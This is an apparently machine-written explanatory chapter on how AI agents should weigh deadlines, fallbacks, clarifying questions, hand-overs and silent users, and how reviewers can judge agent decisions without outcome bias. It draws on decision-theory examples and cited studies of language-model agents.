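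The time available for thinking is the time until the deadline minus the time all other steps take. Suppose a sample must be out of an instrument 30 seconds after a measurement. Removing it takes 10 seconds, as in the laboratory study, and preparing and sending the request takes 5, which leaves 15 for the model. Haiku gave 99% of its answers within 8.6 seconds at its low thinking setting and within 14.2 seconds at its high one. Both settings fit, but the high one leaves less than a second to spare and brought no detectable improvement, so the low one is the better choice.

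Ignoring preparation time can make an agent's answers too late to use. When Barazandeh and colleagues started the clock at the measurement instead of when they sent the request, a deliberate gap between requests and other preparation took a median of 4.6 seconds. With a 2.1-second deadline, at least 96.5% of answers in both modes were late, and the system rejected nearly every sample. A faster model could not have fixed this because the delay came before the model received the request.

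The fallback determines how much harm a late answer does. When the researchers rescored the recorded answers as if the system accepted every sample whose answer was late, late answers did far more harm. At deadlines of four and six seconds, multiplying average value by the share of answers that arrived on time then underestimated the advantage of thinking instead of overestimating it. A designer who changes the fallback should therefore also reconsider how long the model may think.

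The fallback for when a model is late can depend on the measurements. A rule that accepts a sample when its latest quality reading is at least 0.8 makes the best decision for about 80% or more of the simulated samples, and a computer can apply it instantly. But the rule would do worse on the samples where it was needed, because Opus took a median of 7.8 seconds over hard decisions and 2.8 seconds over easy ones, and hard decisions were defined as those where simple rules of this kind fail. A designer should therefore judge a fallback by how well it does when the model is late. A laboratory that loses nine times as much from accepting a bad sample as it gains from accepting a good one should accept by default only if at least 90% of the samples in those late cases are good.

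## Deciding when an AI agent should ask a person

An agent can't tell by reasoning alone whether its user would prefer a cheap ticket or a changeable one, but the user knows, so the agent can ask. Asking takes up the user's time, though, and the answer may arrive after the agent has had to commit. So the agent has to decide whether a question is worth asking and how early to ask it.

### Working out what a question is worth

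The value-of-information formula applies to questions just as it does to surveys and trial sales, but an agent that takes requests in ordinary language has no table of states and probabilities to put into it. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the language model supply them. The model lists what the user might want, estimates how likely each possibility is, and finds the action with the best average score. It then drafts several questions. For each one, it predicts how users with different intentions would answer, re-estimates the probabilities after each answer, and finds the best action again. The question's net value is the average improvement in score minus a fixed penalty for interrupting the user. The agent asks the question with the highest net value and repeats the procedure until no question has a positive net value.

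Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight without saying whether the travel dates might change. The agent estimates a 0.7 probability that the user wants a low price and a 0.3 probability that they want a ticket they can change.

| Ticket | Value if the user wants a low price (0.7) | Value if the user wants to make changes (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, fixed | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
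| Changeable | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |

The agent's best choice without asking is the cheap ticket, which has an expected value of 7. If it asks, it will buy the right ticket and get 10 whatever the answer is. Asking therefore raises the expected value by 3, so if the interruption lowers it by 1, the agent should ask.

If past bookings made the agent 95% sure that this user wants a low price, the question would be worth only 0.5, and the agent should book at once. But if it were buying tickets for a group and the values were ten times as high, the question would be worth 5 even if the agent were still 95% sure. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure would ignore this difference in stakes.

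*PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people, includes a robot that uses the cost-loss rule to decide when to ask a question. The robot asks if the estimated need for a question exceeds the cost of interrupting divided by the cost of a mistake. In the flight example, that threshold is 1/10, because asking costs 1 and buying the wrong ticket loses 10.

The agent also has to choose what to ask about. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but would not help the agent choose a flight. Asking when the user has to arrive could settle the choice.

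### How well the method works

Dong and colleagues tested their method with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models had to guess an animal from a list of 100, diagnose one of 15 diseases, predict which of three flights a user would prefer, and shop for a product based on an incomplete description. A correct diagnosis scored 10, and a correct animal guess scored 1.

In one diagnosis, an agent that stopped asking at 90% confidence would have chosen the wrong disease after nine questions, while the value-of-information agent asked thirteen and chose the right one. In an animal guessing game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions with the right animal, although it was only 55% confident. The 90% agent would have asked seventeen.

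The table shows Gemini's combined score on animals and diseases. For each cost, the researchers tried nine settings, then compared the method with the best of several simpler rules.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best simpler rule | What that rule did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked five questions |
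| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Asked nothing |

The method did best when the penalty for asking a question was low or moderate, and it didn't need tuning for each penalty level. When the penalty was very high, it did worse than never asking. Since the agent asks only when it expects a net gain, it must have overestimated how much those questions would help. The models' probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals, so an agent should trust its own estimates less in specialist work.

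Dong and colleagues assume the user can't correct the agent after it acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) allows for corrections. Suppose the cheap ticket comes with a day's free cancellation, and having to correct a wrong booking reduces the value to the user by 2. If the agent buys the ticket and tells the user, the expected value is 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4, compared with 10 − 1 = 9 for asking first. With no refund, buying without asking is worth 7. Questions are therefore most valuable just before a commitment. Acting first also works only if the agent reports its doubts, and many of the agents Zhao and colleagues tested failed to do so.

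In one test, agents planned cooking tasks for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With Llama-3.1-70B, the value-of-information agent satisfied 56% of new users' preferences after seeing examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, the value-of-information agent satisfied about 50%, nearly the same as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

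A second test used ambiguous factual questions. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, only the value-of-information agent reduced the total number of questions and corrections. More reasoning did not replace the method. With reasoning set above a low level, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose its answer.

An answer also doesn't help an agent that can't use it. Huang and colleagues measured how much a question helps by running the same task from the same point with and without it and comparing the results. They used these measurements to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose questions and act on the answers. They repeated the measurements during training because a question can become more or less useful as the agent improves. The trained model had the highest average score in all ten test settings, by up to 13.2 percentage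 points.

### How early the answer has to come

In the timing experiment from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, agents could not ask for a missing detail. Instead, they received it after a set share of the actions the task normally took. The experiment covered 84 tasks and more than 6,000 runs. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and also on DeepSeek V3.2 for the tool-use tasks.

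Timing mattered most when the goal was missing from a tool-use task. An answer 10% of the way through was almost as good as full instructions, while one 70% of the way through no longer helped. The next table gives success rates, in percent, for other missing details.

| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
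| Constraint, tool use | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Constraint, code repair | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
| Data source, code repair | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Goal, office work | 12 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Data source, office work | 19 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 29 |

The goal affects nearly every step. In one task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet but didn't name the format. Agents that were told to use CSV 10% of the way through the task produced it from the start. When they were told at 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five steps, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

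Agents can sometimes find a missing data source themselves by looking through the database, so a person's answer keeps some of its value for longer. Agents that learn of a constraint late may have to redo finished work. When agents learned halfway through a budget report that figures should be in thousands, they rescaled what they had written and sometimes introduced rounding errors. The tool-use tasks provide little evidence about constraints, because agents seldom succeeded even with full instructions.

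In the paper's code repair results, agents did better with every kind of detail than without it, even when they learned it 90% of the way through the task. This contradicts the summary's claim that an answer after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than no answer. In tool use, being given a data source at 90% did seem to hurt, but the samples were small. An agent should therefore ask about the goal within its first few steps, but a late answer can still help if the agent can easily redo its work.

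In a further 300 sessions of office work, three models decided for themselves when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it, so they were not acting entirely on their own initiative. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed only 3% of its tasks, compared with Claude's 11%. These models are about a year old, and the timing of an answer made little difference in office work.

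### Finding the facts that change the plan

More recent models still have trouble deciding what to ask. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling nurses or routing vans, in which an operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. In one task, the first of two vans has to be back by 10:00 and the second by 10:40. Both deadlines sound equally important, but only the first changes the best plan.

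A solver (a program that finds the best plan) calculates what each fact is worth. It finds the safest plan for an agent that doesn't know whether the fact holds, then measures how far that plan could fall short of the best one. If the same plan is best either way, the fact is worth nothing. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the maximum profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so the agent can't avoid the loss by asking. The price of maltose does change the best recipe, so it is worth asking about.

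The table shows how four models did when a simulated operator held the facts. The loss columns are for the first plan, where 0 means the best possible plan and 1 means a plan nobody could carry out. The last two columns show how many facts of each kind the model learned before submitting that plan.

| Model | First plans that could not work | Loss, facts hidden | Loss, all facts given | Useful facts learned | Irrelevant look-alikes learned |
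|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, so most of its losses came from failing to obtain them. It learned useful facts only slightly more often than similar-looking but irrelevant ones. Asking many questions did not solve the problem. On 17 larger tasks, it asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned only 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the irrelevant ones. With only 43 tasks and one run of each, the small differences between learning rates for useful and irrelevant facts are uncertain, but the large drop in performance when facts were hidden is clear.

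The operator in the test answered only questions about specific objects, so the agent learned nothing by asking "Has anything changed today?" Outside the test, a dispatcher might well answer that question, so an agent should usually begin with it. An agent with a solver can also change one uncertain fact, solve the problem again, and ask about that fact only if the best plan changes. Tang and colleagues suggest using a solver to rank questions in this way, but they did not test the idea.

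When agents could revise a plan up to twice after the operator rejected it, their average loss fell to between 0.42 and 0.62. But an agent can't make these revisions if its first plan is a commitment.

People were also less helpful than simulated users usually are. When 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. The main test therefore used an operator adjusted to behave more like these people. On 22 of the smaller tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan could not work in 33% of sessions with real people, compared with 6% when the model received every fact at the start.

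### Sharing one person's attention

A person who supervises several agents can answer only one question at a time. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model agents that can search for a missing fact, ask for it, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. The person is available only some of the time, and an agent can withdraw its question if it finds the answer first.

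An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for a reply. An agent also has to decide when to stop searching. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a fact is in the records, and each search has a 60% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance.

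Wang and colleagues prove that ranking questions by looking at each agent separately can't always give the best order, since answering one agent delays the others. Their model adds a penalty for every period of delay, and their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four agents, the method's total penalty was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and it was 18% to 31% lower than under three common rules. The model has no hard deadlines. Deadlines may require answering a less important question first because its answer will soon be useless.

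A common objection to frequent questions is that people will start approving requests without reading them. Dong and colleagues warn that too many questions can frustrate users and erode trust, but their method applies the same penalty to the twentieth question as to the first. They did not measure whether people become less attentive as questions accumulate.

If attention does fall, asking less could prevent more mistakes, provided the agent is good at recognising which actions are risky. Suppose an agent plans 100 actions, five of them wrong. If it asks about all 100 and the person reads only half the requests, the person will catch 2.5 mistakes on average. If it asks about only the 20 it considers riskiest, and the person reads them all, the person will catch four mistakes if those 20 include four. If they include only two, asking about everything is slightly better.

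*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking a person before every irreversible action, whenever confidence is low, and whenever the cost exceeds a set limit. If this produces too many requests, the designer can make more actions reversible or agree on a budget within which the agent may act alone. Clearer requests may also help. In the system that *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes, each question comes with choices, a recommendation and the facts behind it. This saves the person time, although a recommendation could also make it easier to approve without thinking.

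### Handing over a task the agent may fail

Sometimes an agent lacks the ability to finish a task, rather than a particular fact. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, models a small AI model that can pass its work to a stronger one at any step. Let b be the probability that the small model will succeed and q the probability that the stronger one will. Handing over costs γ, a wrong answer costs L, and each of the n remaining steps costs κ. If the only alternative is to finish alone, the small model should hand over when

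b < q − γ/L + nκ/L.

In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.9, γ is 0.15, L is 1 and κ is 0.002. The threshold is about 0.83 with 39 steps left and 0.75 at the last step. The small model starts with a success probability of 0.6, so under this rule it gives up on most tasks at the first step.

The rule ignores the value of continuing before deciding whether to hand over. One more step carries a penalty of only 0.002 and provides evidence about whether the model is succeeding. The best policy, which Shaikh calculates by backward induction, therefore uses a low threshold at first. It hands over only when the probability of success is below that threshold, which rises from 0.02 to 0.08 before the last step and is 0.75 at the last step. This policy handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right, while the simpler rule handed over 68% and got 93.4% right.

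This best policy would be dangerous with a human helper. It can wait until the last step because the stronger model is always available and has no deadline for its answer. If a person needs half an hour to respond, the agent has to decide at least half an hour before the revision deadline whether to hand over, with weaker evidence than it would have later.

An agent that is confidently wrong will not ask for help. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the small model handed over fewer tasks. Checking the agent's confidence against its past results is therefore more useful than refining the threshold.

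A small test with real models supports handing over early to another model. On 257 programming tasks, a small Qwen model solved 62.3% alone and a larger one solved 80.9%. When a fixed threshold determined when to hand over, the small model passed on 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. Together they generated slightly less text than the small model had alone, because the small model abandoned many failing attempts early. The test did not include the policy that performed best in the simulation.

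### When nobody answers in time

Before asking a question, an agent should consider that the user may not reply in time. Suppose the fare in the flight example expires at 18:00, and the agent will buy the cheap ticket if it hears nothing. A timely reply adds 3 to the expected value, while the interruption subtracts 1 whether or not the user replies. The agent should therefore ask only if the chance of a timely reply is above one third.

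While it waits, the agent can take steps it can easily undo, such as filling in the passenger's details, and leave payment until last. It can also ask the airline to hold the fare, which postpones the revision deadline.

The user and the agent can also agree on a default when the task begins, such as "If I haven't replied by 17:45, buy the cheapest ticket under $200." A good default specifies a time, an action and a limit. If the agent doesn't get an answer about the user's preferences, its best choice is the action with the highest expected value, which may be to do nothing.

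An agent can't treat silence as permission, however. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that offer help unasked, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent must verify consent and may not infer it from behaviour such as ignoring a message. The system in *Research-Native by Construction* likewise never approves a permission request or a high-risk confirmation automatically, no matter how much freedom the user has given it. If the user never authorised a purchase, the agent must let the fare expire, even if buying has the higher expected value. The default avoids this problem because the user consents to it in advance.

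If someone else has the authority to decide, the agent can pass the question up. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system of software agents that does this when a waiting period ends. The system sends the open question to the responsible agent's superior, along with the original objective and the evidence so far, while unrelated work continues. The superior can seek clarification, assign the work to another agent, or remove the need for the answer. Before an agent starts to wait, the system checks that the recipient can reply without needing the waiting agent's result first.

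An agent that may need to pass a question to a second person has to leave that person time to answer. If the user's manager could decide about the flight but usually takes 45 minutes to reply, the agent has to contact the manager by 17:15. If it waits for the user until 17:45, the fare will probably expire before the manager answers.

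## Judging the decision after the information has arrived

If the purchasing agent buys the batch for 60 and demand turns out to be low, it loses 40, but whoever reviews the purchase may find that the agent made no mistake. Buying had an expected gain of 8 when the agent placed the order, and an agent that buys every such batch will lose 40 on about four out of ten.

One loss is weak evidence that the agent made a mistake. Suppose the agent put the probability of high demand at 60%, and the reviewer thinks 40% is equally likely to be the right figure. The chance of a loss is 40% if the agent's figure is right and 60% if the alternative is right. Seeing a loss should therefore raise the reviewer's probability that the agent was wrong only from 50% to 60%.

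### Two yardsticks

A reviewer can compare the agent's action with the best choice given what the agent knew, or with the best choice in hindsight. Given what it knew, buying was the better choice, so its regret is zero whatever the demand turns out to be. In hindsight, not buying was better whenever demand was low, so its regret is 40 in four cases out of ten, or 16 on average, which equals the value of perfect information. A reviewer who judges by hindsight therefore faults the agent for not knowing something it had no way to learn.

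Precautions suffer most from this. Suppose protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 50, and the probability of harm is 0.3.

| Policy | Average cost | Choices that look wrong in hindsight | Average shortfall in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always protect | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| Never protect | 15 | 30% | 12 |

A reviewer who counts mistakes will prefer the policy of never protecting, even though it costs 50% more than the alternative. Adding up the shortfalls ranks the two policies correctly, because hindsight adds the same 7 to the regret of each. The reviewer goes wrong by judging cases one at a time, or by treating a wasted 10 as equal to an avoidable loss of 40. A sound policy can therefore have a high false-alarm rate, as with hurricane evacuations.

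### Outcome bias

People let results affect their judgment of a decision even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain had an operation that would raise his life expectancy by five years but killed 8% of patients. The students rated each decision twice, once after a success and once after a failure, with other cases in between. On average, their ratings were 0.70 points higher after a success. Eight students were asked whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no showed the bias too.

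The students might have suspected that the doctors knew more than the descriptions included. Another experiment therefore used bets settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. The result of a bet he had not made also affected the ratings. When he took the $200, they rated the choice 15.1 if the bet would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

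Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their analysis in advance and repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, showing each person only one outcome. The effect size is the difference between the average ratings, divided by the typical spread of the ratings.

| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Effect size, 2023 | Effect size, 1988 |
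|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The larger effects don't show that the bias has grown, because students in 1988 saw both outcomes, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, found the bias in a US sample of 2,058 people and found it again when the same people answered about four weeks later.

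Most people in the 2023 study thought the outcome should count. The 44 who disagreed still showed outcome bias, with an effect size of 0.64.

Baron and Hershey point out that a reviewer who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as evidence of a bad decision. A result can also improve the probability estimates used in later decisions of the same kind. A player who draws a black card from a deck of unknown composition learns something about the next draw, but one who draws it from an ordinary deck and puts it back does not.

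### Agents that learn from bad luck

Many AI agents write themselves a lesson after each task and read it before the next, so a misjudged result can affect later decisions. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this in 256 simulated jobs, each with a choice of two tools. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full record of both tools and chose one for the next run.

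The 11 models together chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 39.1% of the time after the lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was about four times as large when the record did not say that failures were independent, so that it was reasonable to suspect that the better tool had developed a fault. Lessons from a lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect.

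Telling the models to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. The rate was 3.1% when the models got the same instruction after both successes and failures and could say that nothing needed to change. The models read only one lesson per session, so the experiment can't show whether such errors build up in an agent that stores hundreds of lessons.

### How many decisions a fair test needs

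In the purchasing example, each purchase gains 40 with probability 0.6 and loses 40 otherwise. The average gain is 8, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around it, is 80 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 39. An agent that chooses correctly every time still has a 17% chance of an overall loss after ten purchases.

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases, n. For an average of 8 to lie two standard errors above zero,

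n = (2 × 39.2/8)² ≈ 96.

Even 96 independent purchases are a weak test, because the observed average is about as likely to fall below 8 as above it. The reviewer needs about 194 independent purchases for an 80% chance of a result at least two standard errors above zero.

A reviewer needs fewer cases to compare two policies if both are applied to the same cases. Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether an agent does better if it first runs the trial sale that is right 80% of the time. The true advantage is 8 per batch, ignoring the price of the trial. If each policy handles different batches, the reviewer needs about 136 batches per policy before the expected difference is two standard errors above zero. If both policies are applied to the same batches, 40 are enough, because the policies differ only when the trial is unfavourable and the luck they share cancels out. This works only if the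 reviewer can find out the demand for batches the agent declined.

All these figures assume independent cases. If ten counties evacuate for one storm and it turns out to sea, the record shows ten false alarms, but they all come from the same change of course. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula

effective number of cases = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose the agent makes 96 purchases on 12 market days, eight a day, and ρ is 0.3. They are worth only 96/3.1, or about 31 independent purchases. To match 96 independent ones, the agent would have to make about 298 purchases over 37 days.

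Tests of AI agents often repeat a few tasks many times, so the runs are not independent. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines one collection in which 520 runs covered only 13 tasks and carried as much information as about 30 independent runs. To measure uncertainty, the paper repeatedly draws whole tasks at random, with all their runs, and recalculates the result each time. A reviewer can do the same with decisions grouped by storm or market day.

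Luck can easily look like skill in trading results. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models trade in replays of three periods of the US stock market. When two runs of the same model differed only in their random seed, their returns differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models in the 2026 period was 8.7 points, so one run of each could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

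Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to random stocks from the same sector on the same day, which removes much of the luck from market movements. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, while an agent with no skill would average the 50th. None of the 91 runs earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common investment styles explained.

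### What to record at the time

A reviewer needs to know what information was available at the time to judge a decision by it. The decision ledger described earlier records the choice, the alternatives, the evidence and the revision deadline. A log for later review should also include probabilities and the reason for not waiting. The table shows an entry for a purchase where the price is about to rise.

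| Entry | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Options and payoffs | Buy at 60 or decline; the batch will be worth 100 or 20 | Whether the agent overlooked a better option |
| Probabilities | 0.6 for high demand | Whether such estimates prove accurate over many cases |
| Revision deadline | When the order goes out; the offer at 60 ends on Friday | Whether the agent committed earlier than it had to |
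| Information expected | Reliable demand figures in a month | Whether they arrived on time |
| Reason for not waiting | The price will rise to 90, so waiting is worth 6 and buying now is worth 8 | Whether the price did rise |
| Action carried out | Order sent on Thursday at 15:10 | Whether the system used the agent's answer or a fallback |

An agent's reason for not waiting is often itself a forecast. If the price usually stays at 60 after the agent predicts a rise, the agent is buying too early, even if most of its purchases make money.

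The agent has to record its decision before the result is known, because an AI model that reconstructs the decision later is likely to use knowledge that the agent did not have. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models economic data from past months and asked them for market predictions. Adding the date made all six of the 2026 models more pessimistic about crisis months relative to calm ones, although the data had not changed. When Jia put the wrong date on the data, the pessimism tended to follow the date.

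The log should also record when each piece of news became available. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when a program matched news to prices by date. But many headlines had come out after the market closed, and when the program used the minute of publication, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

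Failed steps belong in the log too, because the final result may not show them. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that guessed unknown facts and planned all the way to the goal with agents that relied only on what they had observed. Both kinds reached the goal about equally often, but the agents that guessed usually had many more failed attempts. They could try again in the simulation, but in other settings a failed commitment might have ended the task.

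### Checking the probabilities

With a log, a reviewer can check for overconfidence as described earlier, grouping the entries by stated probability and comparing that probability with how often the predicted outcomes occurred. If the two match, the agent is well calibrated.

Suppose the log contains 50 independent estimates of 0.6, and demand was high in 24 of those cases. If the estimates are right, the expected number is 30 with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so chance could explain the shortfall. But if the true frequency were 24 in 50, buying would lose 1.6 on average, so the reviewer can't tell from 50 cases whether the agent should keep buying. With 192 out of 400, the same frequency would be almost five standard deviations too low, and the reviewer could be confident that the estimates were too high.

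The same check works for false alarms. If an agent took protective action 40 times against threats to which it had assigned an average probability of 0.25, about ten of the threats should have been real, so thirty false alarms are no cause for concern. If only three were real, the agent probably overestimates the danger and should correct its probabilities rather than change its threshold for acting.

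The log should include the cases in which the agent declined or waited, because the estimates that led it to act are more likely to be too high, as winning bids are.

Good calibration alone doesn't make an agent's estimates useful. If demand is high 60% of the time, an agent that always gives high demand a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated. An agent that runs the trial sale first and then gives a probability of 0.86 or 0.27, depending on the result, is also perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are more informative. The Brier score measures this difference by averaging the squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and the first agent would score 0.24 and the second about 0.16.

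### Whether an agent settled too soon

A log shows when an agent committed, but not whether it had already stopped responding to evidence. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this inside a model. They had Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, answer each of 100 questions ten times by searching for information. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents its processing, and measured how similar these states were across the ten runs of each question.

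Questions with more similar hidden states at step four tended to vary less in their total number of steps (correlation −0.35). The same pattern held for two other models, and for Llama on a second set of questions. Given three partial runs each of a stable question and a variable one, a monitor could tell which was which about 81% of the time.

Much of the relationship arose because runs that found similar documents had similar hidden states and went on to behave similarly. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After adjusting for this similarity, the hidden states added no detectable predictive value. The relationship also disappeared on the harder half of the questions.

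The hidden states were about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong as on those it got right, so similarity was not a sign that the answer was right. When Mehta and Datta told the model partway through to commit to a strategy, its behaviour varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but its answers were no more accurate.

The method measures whether separate runs have become alike, not whether an agent changes its plan within a run, so it cannot show that any single run settled too soon. Ten runs may agree at step four because the evidence already points clearly to one answer. To show that a commitment was premature, researchers would have to give a running agent evidence that ought to change its plan, while it can still change it, and see whether it does.
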